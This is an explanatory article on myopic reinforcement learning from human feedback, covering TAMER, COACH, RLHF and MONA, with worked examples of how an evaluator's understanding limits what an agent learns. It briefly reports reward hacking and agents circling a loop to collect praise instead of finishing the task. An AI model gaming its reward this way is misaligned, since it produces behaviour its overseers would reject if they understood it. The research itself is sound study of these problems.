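# Myopic training on human feedback and the limit set by human understanding of strategy

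## What is myopic training on human feedback?

Myopic training on human feedback is a machine learning method in which a person, called the evaluator, scores each action of an AI system, called the agent, as it happens. Only that score makes the agent more or less likely to repeat the action, regardless of what happens later. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In most reinforcement learning, by contrast, a reward can count in favour of actions taken long before it.

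Suppose a chess pupil learns only from the score her coach gives each move as soon as she plays it. In one game, she gives up a rook for an attack that will win eight moves later. If the coach sees the attack coming, he gives the move a high score and she learns to play it again. If he sees only a lost rook, he gives it a low score, and winning the game doesn't change that score. A pupil who learned from the results of her games might eventually find out that the sacrifice works, whatever her coach thought of it.

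A score like the coach's, based on the consequences he expects rather than those that followed, is called approval. His understanding of chess limits which strategies his approval can reward. Researchers disagree about how tight that limit is in practice, how to raise it, and whether it might be worth keeping for safety.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning divides a task into time steps. At step t the agent is in some situation, the state sₜ, and takes an action aₜ. Its policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning consists of changing the policy. After each action comes a reward rₜ, a single number. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now to the end of the task:

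Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 1, a reward at the end of the task counts as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and textbooks call such an agent myopic.

The horizon, T, is the number of steps ahead over which training lets later rewards influence the present action. It can end abruptly, when the task ends, or gradually, as discounting shrinks the weight of later rewards. A gradual horizon is commonly measured as 1/(1 − γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, and a reward that far away still keeps about 37 per cent of its weight. How much time this covers depends on how long a step lasts. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) mentions a system that was less far-sighted than its γ of 0.99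 suggests, because its steps lasted 5 milliseconds and a reward one second away kept only about 13 per cent of its weight.

The discount factor γ determines whether the chess sacrifice has a higher return than a quiet move. Suppose that reward counts material, and that the sacrifice loses 5 points now and gains 20 points three moves later, while the quiet move gains 1 point now and nothing afterwards. The quiet move's return is 1 at any γ. The sacrifice's return is −5 at γ = 0 and −5 + 0.9³ × 20, or about 9.6, at γ = 0.9. It exceeds the quiet move's return when γ is above about 0.67.

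The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return if the agent follows its policy from state s. Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows its policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the policy would usually do in that state. If the pupil picks either of her two moves with equal probability, at γ = 0.9 the position has a value of about 5.3, the sacrifice has an advantage of about +4.3, and the quiet move has an advantage of about −4.3. These numbers depend on the policy as well as the position. If a pupil gives up the rook but doesn't know how to continue, she will never collect the 20 points, so the sacrifice is worth −5 for her.

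An agent that learns from late rewards has to work out which earlier actions led to them, which is called the credit assignment problem. A player who wins after sixty moves knows that some of them were good, but she cannot tell from the result which ones. Reinforcement learning algorithms solve this problem statistically, over many games. In myopic training, the evaluator has to solve it instead, by judging what each move contributes.

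### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task and developers adjust the agent's policy until it gives high probability to the person's action in each recorded situation. This procedure uses no reward or return, so the learner optimises zero steps ahead, and any foresight in its behaviour comes from the demonstrator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, names several drawbacks. Demonstrations have to come from experts, and much of the planning behind a good action is hard to see in the action itself. Even a perfect imitator can outperform its demonstrator only by being faster and more consistent. Some tasks can hardly be demonstrated at all, for example because a robot has more moving parts than a person can control through a simple interface.

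*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, or "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a method based on the fact that judging is often easier than doing. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance with push-buttons. The algorithm fits a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the signal the trainer would give to any action in any state, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. When the trainer gives no signal, the algorithm doesn't update the model, since the trainer may have looked away or stopped. Human reactions lag behind a fast agent, so in tasks with several steps a second version of TAMER spreads each signal over the last few actions.

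TAMER never adds up future signals, so in the terms above it runs at γ = 0. Knox and Stone chose this deliberately. They argued that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the button, so the signal directly labels how good the action was, and summing later signals would be needless computation. The trainer's score therefore takes the place of Q(s, a). Whether real trainers judge this way is an empirical question, which Knox and Stone later took up in experiments on discounting.

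The drawback, they write in their 2014 article, is that the trainer has to micromanage the agent at γ = 0. Her signals can convey a policy, but not a goal that the agent might find a better way to reach. Leike and colleagues make the same criticism of TAMER and of COACH, a 2017 algorithm that treats the human signal as an advantage instead of a value. Both leave credit assignment to the user, which limits the agent's ingenuity. They also note that, unlike imitation, this kind of training could let a person teach a backflip she cannot do herself, by rewarding the individual movements that produce it.

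Scoring every action takes far too much human time when an agent needs thousands of hours of practice. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by asking for comparisons, and few of them. Contractors saw two video clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, a neural network that assigns a predicted reward to each step. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, the model takes the probability that a person prefers the first to be

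P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

So a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The agent then practises against the reward model without a person watching. People give feedback on less than 1 per cent of its experience. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from about 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour.

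Most people now call this recipe reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the policy. The horizon is set when optimising the policy, and the 2017 experiments used a long one, with a discount factor of 0.99 for the Atari games and 0.995 for the robots. The Atari games ran at about fifteen steps a second, so an event five seconds away still counted nearly half as much as an immediate one, although the raters had never judged a clip even half that long.

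### Why a chat reply counts as a single step

Developers applied the same method to language models but changed the horizon to a single reply. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model received a customer's prompt and wrote one reply, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. The paper calls this a bandit environment because, as with a slot machine, each action earns one payout and there is no later state for it to affect.

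*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in November 2026, still gives this as the usual formulation, with a horizon of T = 1. Lambert also notes that implementations usually set γ = 1, which appears to contradict the one-step horizon because a discount factor of 1 gives future rewards the same weight as immediate ones.

The contradiction disappears once we distinguish two kinds of step, the token and the whole reply. A reply consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model produces one after another. The reward comes at the end, and γ = 1 passes it back undiminished to every token, so a dull opening sentence that sets up a good argument gets full credit for the argument. Training therefore takes later tokens into account within a reply. At the level of the conversation, however, the whole reply is one action, and the horizon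 ends with that reply.

Suppose a user asks which laptop to buy. One reply names a model straight away. Another asks about budget and intended use, which would lead to better advice two messages later. The training episode ends before those messages are written, so the second reply earns a high score only if the rater, like the chess coach, can tell while reading it that it would lead to better advice.

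Training on long conversations can still be myopic. The simplest method, as *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) explains, is to treat the dialogue so far as the prompt and optimise only the last turn. The model then sees the earlier turns but gets no credit for how its reply affects later ones. The paper calls this single-turn treatment the root cause of language models' trouble with planning over many rounds of dialogue. That claim may be too strong, since the paper is also proposing a remedy, but a survey of the field, *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), points the same way, citing two 2024 benchmarks on which RLHF often did little for multi-turn performance or even harmed it.

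RLHF does not require the one-step form. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proposes that people compare entire conversations, because the long-term effect of a single turn may not be apparent at the time. Lambert also acknowledges that developers can model a dialogue as a longer-horizon task.

### Three things that "myopic" can mean

Myopic training reinforces each action using only feedback on that action, and nothing later. "Myopic" here describes only the training rule. Writers also use the word for short-sighted evaluators and for short-sighted thinking inside an agent, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one of the three for evidence about another.

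TAMER's training rule is short-sighted, but its designers relied on the human evaluator to look ahead. If a grandmaster coaches the chess pupil, she will learn deep sacrifices, even though she is still scored on each move and not on the result of the game.

The Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues reversed this arrangement. The researchers told contractors to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and to "only decide on actions you actually witness in the clip", which made the evaluation very short-sighted. But the training rule added up predicted rewards over a hundred steps or more. A rater who knew only that hitting an enemy ship is good could therefore train the agent in the manoeuvres that lead up to the hit, including ones whose purpose he would have missed if asked to score them individually.

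Whether training is myopic does not determine whether the agent looks ahead when it chooses an action. Lambert introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that earns a point for every step on which the room stays within two degrees of 70°F. Training can reward it for comfort over a whole episode, with no human evaluator, but it might still learn to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise, which involves no looking ahead. A pupil under purely myopic training, meanwhile, may well learn to calculate. If her coach is a grandmaster who scores moves by what they lead to eight moves later, the surest way to predict his score is to work out those eight moves herself. She can still do this with γ set to 0, which only means that training rewards her for predicting his approval, whether or not the attack later succeeds.

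The chess coach's blind spot therefore comes from the training rule and the evaluator together. A better coach would shrink it, and rewarding the pupil for wins would give her a way around it. Thinking harder at the board does neither as long as her only reward is the coach's score, because she gets better at predicting that score, including the low one he will give a sacrifice he does not understand.

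## Why can the agent not surpass what its evaluator understands?

An agent trained myopically on approval does best by taking whichever action its evaluator would score highest. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari experiments, has argued that such an agent's decisions can be no better than its own ability or its evaluator's, whichever is lower, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. He admits that this is a drawback in chess, where the agent would play the moves its evaluator thinks are good instead of the moves that are actually good.

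Let H(s, a) be the score the evaluator would give to action a in state s, and let Q*(s, a) be the return that would follow from a if the agent played perfectly afterwards. As in TAMER, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score, Ĥ(s, a). Training corrects Ĥ only where it differs from H, so it leaves any difference between H and Q* in place. Once the agent predicts the evaluator perfectly, extra capability brings no extra reward. The return it gets at that point is the ceiling, the best performance that training on this evaluator's judgements rewards.

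In this argument, the evaluator's ability is his ability to judge, so a coach who recognises a brilliant move only when his pupil plays it can still train her to play better than he does. His scores don't need to be accurate, as long as he gives the best move the highest score. If he thinks a sacrifice gains half a pawn when it really gains a queen, she still learns to play it, provided he thinks every alternative gains less.

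The size of the scores matters when the agent is unsure what the evaluator will say. Christiano's example is an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. It believes the evaluator knows whether the bridge will hold. If the evaluator always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected score of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If he instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0.9 for the detour and −100 for crossing one that collapses, crossing has an expected score of about −0.01, and the agent takes the detour. Even a well-informed evaluator can therefore get poor decisions from a less informed agent if his scores don't reflect how much is at stake.

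Leike and colleagues object that myopic training leaves credit assignment to the user, and they add that it also makes the user responsible for avoiding bad long-term consequences. They still think it might be enough for tasks in which people can assign credit fairly easily.

### A worked example

An example task has two states, and its rewards are added up without discounting (γ = 1). In state A the agent can hold, which gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, or sacrifice, which gives −1 and leads to state B. In B it can retreat for a reward of 2 or press on for a reward of 10, and either choice ends the task. A human expert would hold in A. In B he would retreat, because he doesn't see what pressing on achieves. Some practice runs start in B, so every learner experiences both states.

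| Learner | In A | In B | Return from A | Return from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the human | hold | retreat | 3 | 2 |
| Maximises immediate reward plus the value of the human's policy | hold | press on | 3 | 10 |
| The same, after the evaluator revalues B at 10 | sacrifice | press on | 9 | 10 |
| Full reinforcement learning | sacrifice | press on | 9 | 10 |

The agent in the second row trains myopically on the immediate reward, which the environment measures, plus an approval equal to what the human's own policy would earn from the next state. In B both actions end the task, so the agent compares 10 with 2 and learns to press on, which the human would not have done. In A it compares 3 for holding with −1 + 2 = 1 for sacrificing, so it holds.

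The agent now knows how to earn 10 from B, but this doesn't change its choice in A. The approval for sacrificing depends on what the human evaluator would earn from B, which is still 2. Full reinforcement learning would pass the 10 back to A, so the agent would compare 3 with −1 + 10 = 9 and sacrifice. The myopic agent also sacrifices once the evaluator revalues B at 10. Any value above 4 would be enough, so the evaluator could underestimate B by almost 6 points without changing the agent's choice.

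The improvement in B came entirely from the measured reward. If the agent had learned only from the evaluator's scores, as in TAMER, and the evaluator had given the highest score to the action he would have taken himself, the agent would have retreated in B and matched the imitator in both states.

### What the approval has to equal

In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove two theorems about agents that learn from immediate reward plus approval at γ = 0. By the first, the trained agent is optimal if the approval for each action equals the expected return, under an optimal policy, from the state that the action leads to. This is because immediate reward plus this approval is Q*(s, a), and a policy that takes the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal by definition. In the A/B example, the approval for sacrificing would be 10.

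The result shows that a one-step horizon is not itself the obstacle. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018) reached the same conclusion for imitation learning in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*. A learner with a perfect estimate of the value of every state only needs to look one step ahead. But the first theorem requires an evaluator who already knows the value of every state under perfect play, and such an evaluator could play perfectly without the agent by checking where each action leads.

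The second theorem assumes only that the approval equals the true value of some expert's policy, and the expert may be mediocre. The trained agent's return is then at least as high as the expert's from every state. To see why, suppose the expert plays as usual except for his first action, which he replaces with the one that has the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. His return can't fall, since his usual action was among the options. Making the same replacement at the second step, then the third, and so on never lowers the return, and replacing every action this way gives the trained agent's policy. Textbooks call this policy improvement. Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as a "1-step improvement" on the expert and imitation as a "0-step" improvement. The second row of the table is an example of policy improvement, with a gain of 8 points from B and none from A.

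The second theorem requires the evaluator to know exactly how well he would do, including in states he would never choose to enter, but it doesn't require him to play well. If he is overconfident, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose that pressing on yields 0 instead of 10, and that he believes he could earn 6 from B when he would really earn 2. Sacrificing then appears to be worth −1 + 6 = 5, so the agent sacrifices, retreats, and ends up with 1, whereas an imitator would have earned 3.

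If pressing on does yield 10, the same overconfidence leads the agent to sacrifice, press on and end up with 9. The agent has then learned a strategy from the evaluator's mistake that the evaluator doesn't understand. So the agent can surpass its evaluator's understanding by luck, but training gives it no dependable way to find the strategies he has missed.

Both theorems also measure success by return under the environment's reward. If that reward poorly measures what people want, a guarantee of higher return is worth less.

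The improvement step can be repeated. After the first round, the evaluator estimates what the agent's new policy would earn, rather than what his own would, and the agent improves on that new policy. This alternation is called policy iteration, and it leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the evaluations are exact (Bertsekas, 2021, *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*). The A/B task needs two rounds. In the first, the agent learns to press on. The evaluator then revalues B at 10, and in the second round the agent learns to sacrifice. Progress can be slow on longer tasks. If a chess attack succeeds only on its eighth move, and the coach would get every move wrong, each round may correct only one more move, working backwards from the last.

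In these later rounds, the evaluator needs to know how well the agent does. He might learn this just by watching the agent, even if he never learns to play that way himself. If so, the limit on the agent's performance rises with every round. But approval now depends on observed results, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can bring back reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it.

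### How much a wrong estimate can cost

Real evaluators don't know the value of every state exactly. Sun and colleagues calculated how much their errors can cost. Let V*(s) be the return from state s under perfect play, V̂(s) an estimate of it, and ε the largest gap between the two in any state. The agent picks the best plan for its next k steps, counting actual rewards for those steps and relying on V̂ for everything afterwards. Compared with perfect play, it loses at most

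2γᵏε / (1 − γᵏ).

Training on immediate reward plus approval is the case k = 1, with the approval supplying V̂, discounted by γ.

The 2 is there because the estimate might overrate the state at the end of a bad plan by ε and underrate the state at the end of a good plan by ε, so the agent may prefer a plan that is worse by 2ε. Those end states are k steps away, so discounting reduces the loss to 2γᵏε. After k steps the agent chooses again and can make the same mistake, with the loss reduced by a further factor of γᵏ. The total is 2γᵏε(1 + γᵏ + γ²ᵏ + …), which adds up to the formula.

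With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the loss is at most 18 for k = 1, about 8.5 for k = 2 and about 1.07 for k = 10. If each reward is between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10, so the bound for k = 1 excludes no policy. If perfect play would earn the full 10, the bound for k = 10 guarantees nearly nine tenths of that.

Sun and colleagues constructed a task in which the worst case very nearly occurs. It has two parallel roads, and a traveller can switch between them at every step. Each step on the upper road costs nothing, and each step on the lower road costs 1. The true future cost of being on the upper road is 0, and that of being on the lower road is 1, since the traveller can leave it at once. If the evaluator estimates these costs at 0.51 and 0.49, each estimate is off by only 0.51, but the two roads are in the wrong order. An agent that looks one step ahead then takes the lower road every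 time. At γ = 0.9 its total cost is 9, just under the 9.18 that the formula allows.

Looking two steps ahead helps because the agent then counts the first toll itself before relying on the evaluator. It plans to take the upper road and then the lower one. If it carries out the whole plan before making another, it pays on every second step, about 4.3 in total. If it replans after every step, it keeps postponing the lower road and never pays. The proof of the formula in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) assumes that the agent carries out all k steps before replanning. Many planning systems don't, so the formula may overestimate or underestimate their losses.

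Looking ahead requires predicting what each action leads to, and the agent's model of the world may be wrong, so the bound from Sikchi and colleagues also has a term for the model's error. This error is the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the extra term is 180 times the error, whatever the horizon. Ten-step planning with ε = 1 therefore guarantees something only if the error is below about 5 per cent, because above that the possible loss exceeds the 10 points available. Similarly, a coach who calculates ten moves ahead is limited by how well he predicts the opponent's replies.

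The formula divides by zero at γ = 1. For tasks of a fixed length, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) gives a version without discounting. If a task has H steps, the agent looks h steps ahead, and each update of the value estimate is off by at most ε, then the agent loses at most (2H/h)ε. The A/B task has two steps and the human undervalues B by 8 points, so the bound for a one-step agent is 32 points, though it actually loses 6. Bounds like these have to hold for the worst possible task, so they can be much larger than the loss in a particular one.

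Sun and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated control tasks, using a value estimate fitted to demonstrations by an already trained program. On two pendulum tasks, a hopping robot and a swimming robot, agents with a one-step horizon learned very little. They needed a horizon of roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the task's length to perform well. The researchers attributed this to the estimate, because the demonstrations had probably covered only a small part of the situations a robot can get into. On a simpler task, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the one-step agents did well on average. No person evaluated the agents in these experiments, but human evaluators have a similar weakness. They know least about the states that their own way of playing never reaches, and an unfamiliar strategy leads to those states.

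### A longer horizon can lower the return

The formula's guarantee improves steadily as the horizon grows, but actual performance may not. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample with a single decision, up or down, followed by a fixed sequence of rewards on each path. An agent that considers one step goes up and earns 91, the highest possible return, while an agent that considers two steps goes down and earns −91.

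Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on the upper path and −1, 10 and −100 on the lower path would produce this result. The upper path leads by 1 to −1 after one step, the lower path leads by 9 to −9 after two, and the upper path leads by 91 to −91 after three. The one-step agent is lucky that the path with the better first reward is also the better path overall. An agent that considers all three steps would also go up, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that perfect optimisation over the whole task can never do worse than optimisation over a shorter horizon. Extending the horizon to only part of the task can make the outcome better or worse.

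Neither of the two short-sighted agents has an evaluator. They ignore everything beyond their horizon, which amounts to estimating its value at zero. For the one-step agent in this example, that estimate is wrong by 90 points on either path. An evaluator who could say roughly what each path leads to would correct the two-step agent's choice. Under the rewards above, the evaluator would only have to value the upper path's last stage at over 18 points more than the lower path's, when the true difference is 200.

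This makes it harder to treat the horizon as a setting that trades safety against performance, as Farquhar and colleagues do. They concede that even claiming that less myopic training tends to produce higher-reward policies requires strong assumptions about the tasks an agent will face.

### Feedback that looks the same in two worlds

An evaluator's errors do the most damage when the agent can't detect them from his feedback. In the A/B task, suppose pressing on pays 10 in one possible world and 0 in another. The evaluator can't tell which world he is in, so he gives the same scores in both, and the agent learns only from those scores. If it holds, it misses 6 points if pressing on pays 10, and if it sacrifices and presses on, it ends up 4 points worse off than holding if pressing on pays 0. By sacrificing 60 per cent of the time, it keeps its average loss to 2.4 points in either world, and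 no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

Neither a better learning algorithm nor more scores from the same evaluator would help here. Measuring the actual reward for pressing on, even once, would show whether that was the better choice.

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) proves a more general result. It considers a set of hard cases in which the feedback is wrong, and two worlds that differ only in those cases. With a limited number of queries, a learner can't reliably tell the worlds apart, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. Some loss is therefore unavoidable, and its size depends partly on how common the hard cases are. The paper also proves that the learner can overcome this barrier with an oracle that directs its queries to the hard cases, but this helps only if such an oracle exists. The chess coach can't serve as one because he doesn't know which sacrifices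 he misjudges, and if he did, he would already be well on the way to judging them correctly.

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) presents a related model, which treats the evaluator as a two-stage communication channel. What people really want shapes the evaluator's judgement, and that judgement shapes the feedback. Each stage can lose information, and an agent that sees only the feedback cannot recover what the judgement left out. The paper attributes much of this loss to the evaluator's limited cognitive capacity, which it treats as a frequent bottleneck.

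There is some direct evidence that even careful evaluators miss a good deal of what they are shown. Casper and colleagues distinguish between evaluators who lack information and evaluators who have it but can't use it well. They consider the first problem tractable, since developers can show people more, and the second fundamental. As evidence for the second, they cite a 2022 experiment in which people checked a model's summaries of passages. The evaluators had unlimited time and all the information they needed, but they still missed more than half of the critical errors. A long strategy is far harder to check than a short summary. The limit on the agent depends on what an evaluator notices when he gives his score, which may be much less than he could in principle have worked out.

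## Does human feedback already look ahead?

Knox and Stone set γ to 0 in TAMER because they assumed that trainers look ahead. If trainers do, each score already reflects the consequences they expect, and an agent that adds up later scores counts those consequences twice. If trainers react only to what they have just seen, an agent that ignores later scores doesn't account for later consequences at all. Whether a longer horizon helps or harms the agent therefore depends on what people mean by their feedback.

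### What happens when an agent adds up praise

Nearly all the other systems that learned from human reward, built before TAMER or alongside it, discounted steeply. Their γ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas it is rarely below 0.9 with a programmed reward. Knox and Stone suspected that designers had ended up with these values because people praise more than they criticise. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly praise.

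Praise can keep an agent from finishing its task if the agent adds up future rewards. Suppose an agent next to its goal can earn 3 points by stepping into it, which ends the task, or half a point per step by walking round a loop. Walking round the loop forever is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) points, which is about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. So the agent steps into the goal at γ = 0.7 and avoids it at the two higher values. At γ = 1 the loop's value is infinite, so it exceeds any finite reward for reaching the goal. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit.

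They looked for positive circuits in a grid of 30 cells, where a simulated robot had to find water by a route of at least 19 moves. Forty-two people trained the robot over the internet with two keys, worth +1 and −1. Each person got a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, assigned at random. The higher the discount factor, the less often the robot managed to reach the water five times in the 300 steps allowed. The groups had only 7 to 10 people each, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0006). The rewards given by 35 of the 42 trainers, or 83 per cent, contained at least one positive circuit. (The article's preview of its results puts the figure at 86.6 per cent.)

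Trainers adapted their feedback to the robot they were training. At γ = 0, all of them gave mostly positive reward, while at γ = 0.99 and above, most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer whose robot had γ = 0.9 complained that it responded only to the punishment key.

The valley car experiment gave a similar result. Knox and Stone had new agents optimise reward models fitted to 19 people's feedback, using various discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible driving, even though the agents collected more predicted human reward than at γ = 0. These people had trained their cars at γ = 0 and might have scored a far-sighted car differently, so the grid experiment is stronger evidence. In both tasks, though, people seem to have pressed a key to mean "good move", and agents that treated each press as a point to collect performed badly.

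People also seem to find short-sighted learners more natural to teach. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked 305 people to teach a virtual dog to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher would need the same number of steps, about 11 on average, whatever the dog's discount factor (γ). Participants could see the dog's current preferences on screen, yet they succeeded in 56 per cent of sessions at γ = 0, 42 per cent at γ = 0.45 and 28 per cent at γ = 0.9.

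### A task that never ends

A positive circuit is attractive because reaching the goal ends the reward. Knox and Stone therefore changed the grid task so that the robot returned to the start after finding the water and kept receiving reward. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so general praise no longer favours delaying the goal.

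The robots in both versions of the task used an algorithm called VI-TAMER. Like TAMER, it fits a model Ĥ(s, a) of the trainer's reward. At the same time it keeps recalculating the value of every cell by a standard method called value iteration:

V(s) ← the maximum over actions a of [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)],

where s′ is the cell that action a leads to. The algorithm goes through the whole grid about 40 times between one move and the next, so the robot acts almost optimally for whatever reward model it has at that moment. If it still performs badly, the fault lies in the combination of human reward and discount factor, and not in the optimisation.

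On the endless task, robots taught by 107 trainers did about equally well at every discount factor below 1. Knox and Stone describe the γ = 0.99 group as the first known success in training a far-sighted agent on live human reward. Of the 19 successful robots in that group, 18 could reach the water from all ten test cells off the usual route. When the researchers blocked the shortest route, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only 1 of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none at lower values.

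The blocked route shows the problem with the micromanaging that γ = 0 requires. A robot that has learned only which way to go from each cell gets stuck when something is in the way. A robot with a high γ can use feedback from the same two keys to learn that the water is worth reaching, and then work out the route itself. In principle it could find a better route than any its trainer knows. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, a 2013 conference paper, list this among the things far-sighted learning does. In their longer article a year later, they call it only a "tantalizing prospect". That description is closer to the evidence, because neither test checked whether a robot had found a route its trainer had missed.

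The success also depended on a small grid. In large tasks, an agent can't recalculate the value of every state between moves and has to concentrate on those nearby. When Knox and Stone restricted the robot in this way, the median time it took to first find the water rose from 70 steps to 250. Their explanation is that the cells near the robot had picked up praise while the unexplored ones still had a value of zero, so it stayed nearby. They recommended myopic learning for practical use and far-sighted learning as a goal for research.

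### Praise for improvement

The score people give an action in a given situation can depend on how the agent usually behaves, although TAMER's designers assumed it did not. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. The dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. On a scale from −50 to 50, people gave the first step of this route an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

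Such scores resemble an advantage, which compares an action with what the agent usually does. Suppose a chess pupil has three moves, worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle move has an advantage of about +5 when she nearly always plays the worst move, but about −5 once she nearly always plays the best. The advantage of the best move shrinks to zero as it becomes a habit. This might be why trainers give less praise as training goes on, although they may also get tired.

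People's scores only loosely resemble the advantage. When an alright dog repeats its usual route, it does no better or worse than usual, so its first step has an advantage of zero. But people gave this dog the lowest average score of the three.

COACH, an algorithm by MacGlashan and colleagues, treats human feedback as an advantage. It makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the feedback. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work this way, but they calculate the advantage from the rewards that follow. In COACH the trainer supplies the advantage, so any foresight has to come from her. If her feedback equals the true advantage, the agent's policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve.

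COACH and TAMER produced different results when used to train a small wheeled robot. One of the researchers taught it to stay still when it saw a ball, by giving many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still. He then gave it a single reward for this, and under TAMER it started to drive forward, because the single reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of how good staying still was. Under COACH, any reward for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again. COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, whereas TAMER learned three. The trainer was an expert who had helped to design one of the two algorithms, so this is more a demonstration than a fair comparison.

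In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can perform poorly even with advantage feedback, the kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant that provably converges whether people's feedback represents advantages, rewards or agreement with a target policy.

### Two models of what a preference means

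Comparisons between clips raise the same question. The formula that Christiano and colleagues used for their Atari and robot experiments assumes that people tend to choose the clip with more reward in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead choose the clip with less regret, which is the amount by which the behaviour in the clip falls short of perfect play. When actions have predictable results and γ = 1,

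regret = V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

where V* is the value of a situation under perfect play. The last term brings in the future, because it depends on where the clip leaves the agent.

The two models give different results in simple cases. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each start five steps from the goal and show two steps.

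| Clip | Sum of rewards | V* at start | V* at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks away from the goal | −2 | −5 | −7 | 4 |
| Agent walks towards the goal | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |

Under the summed-reward model, people should be indifferent between the clips. If we replace the sum of rewards with negative regret in the same formula, people should choose the second clip 98 per cent of the time.

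To see which model fits real choices better, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a game in which a delivery van drives across a grid with tolls, coins and obstacles, and collected 1,812 of their preferences. The regret model fitted slightly better. On choices it had not been fitted to, it gave the option people picked a probability of about 57 per cent (a geometric average), compared with 54 per cent for the summed-reward model and 50 per cent for a coin toss. When the researchers trained agents on small sets of these preferences, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often, but with large sets both models led to near-optimal driving.

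So people's choices do seem to reflect a forecast, though neither model predicts them well. The regret model also assumes that people recognise the best play when they see it, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true when people lack expertise.

### When training mistakes a forecast for a reward

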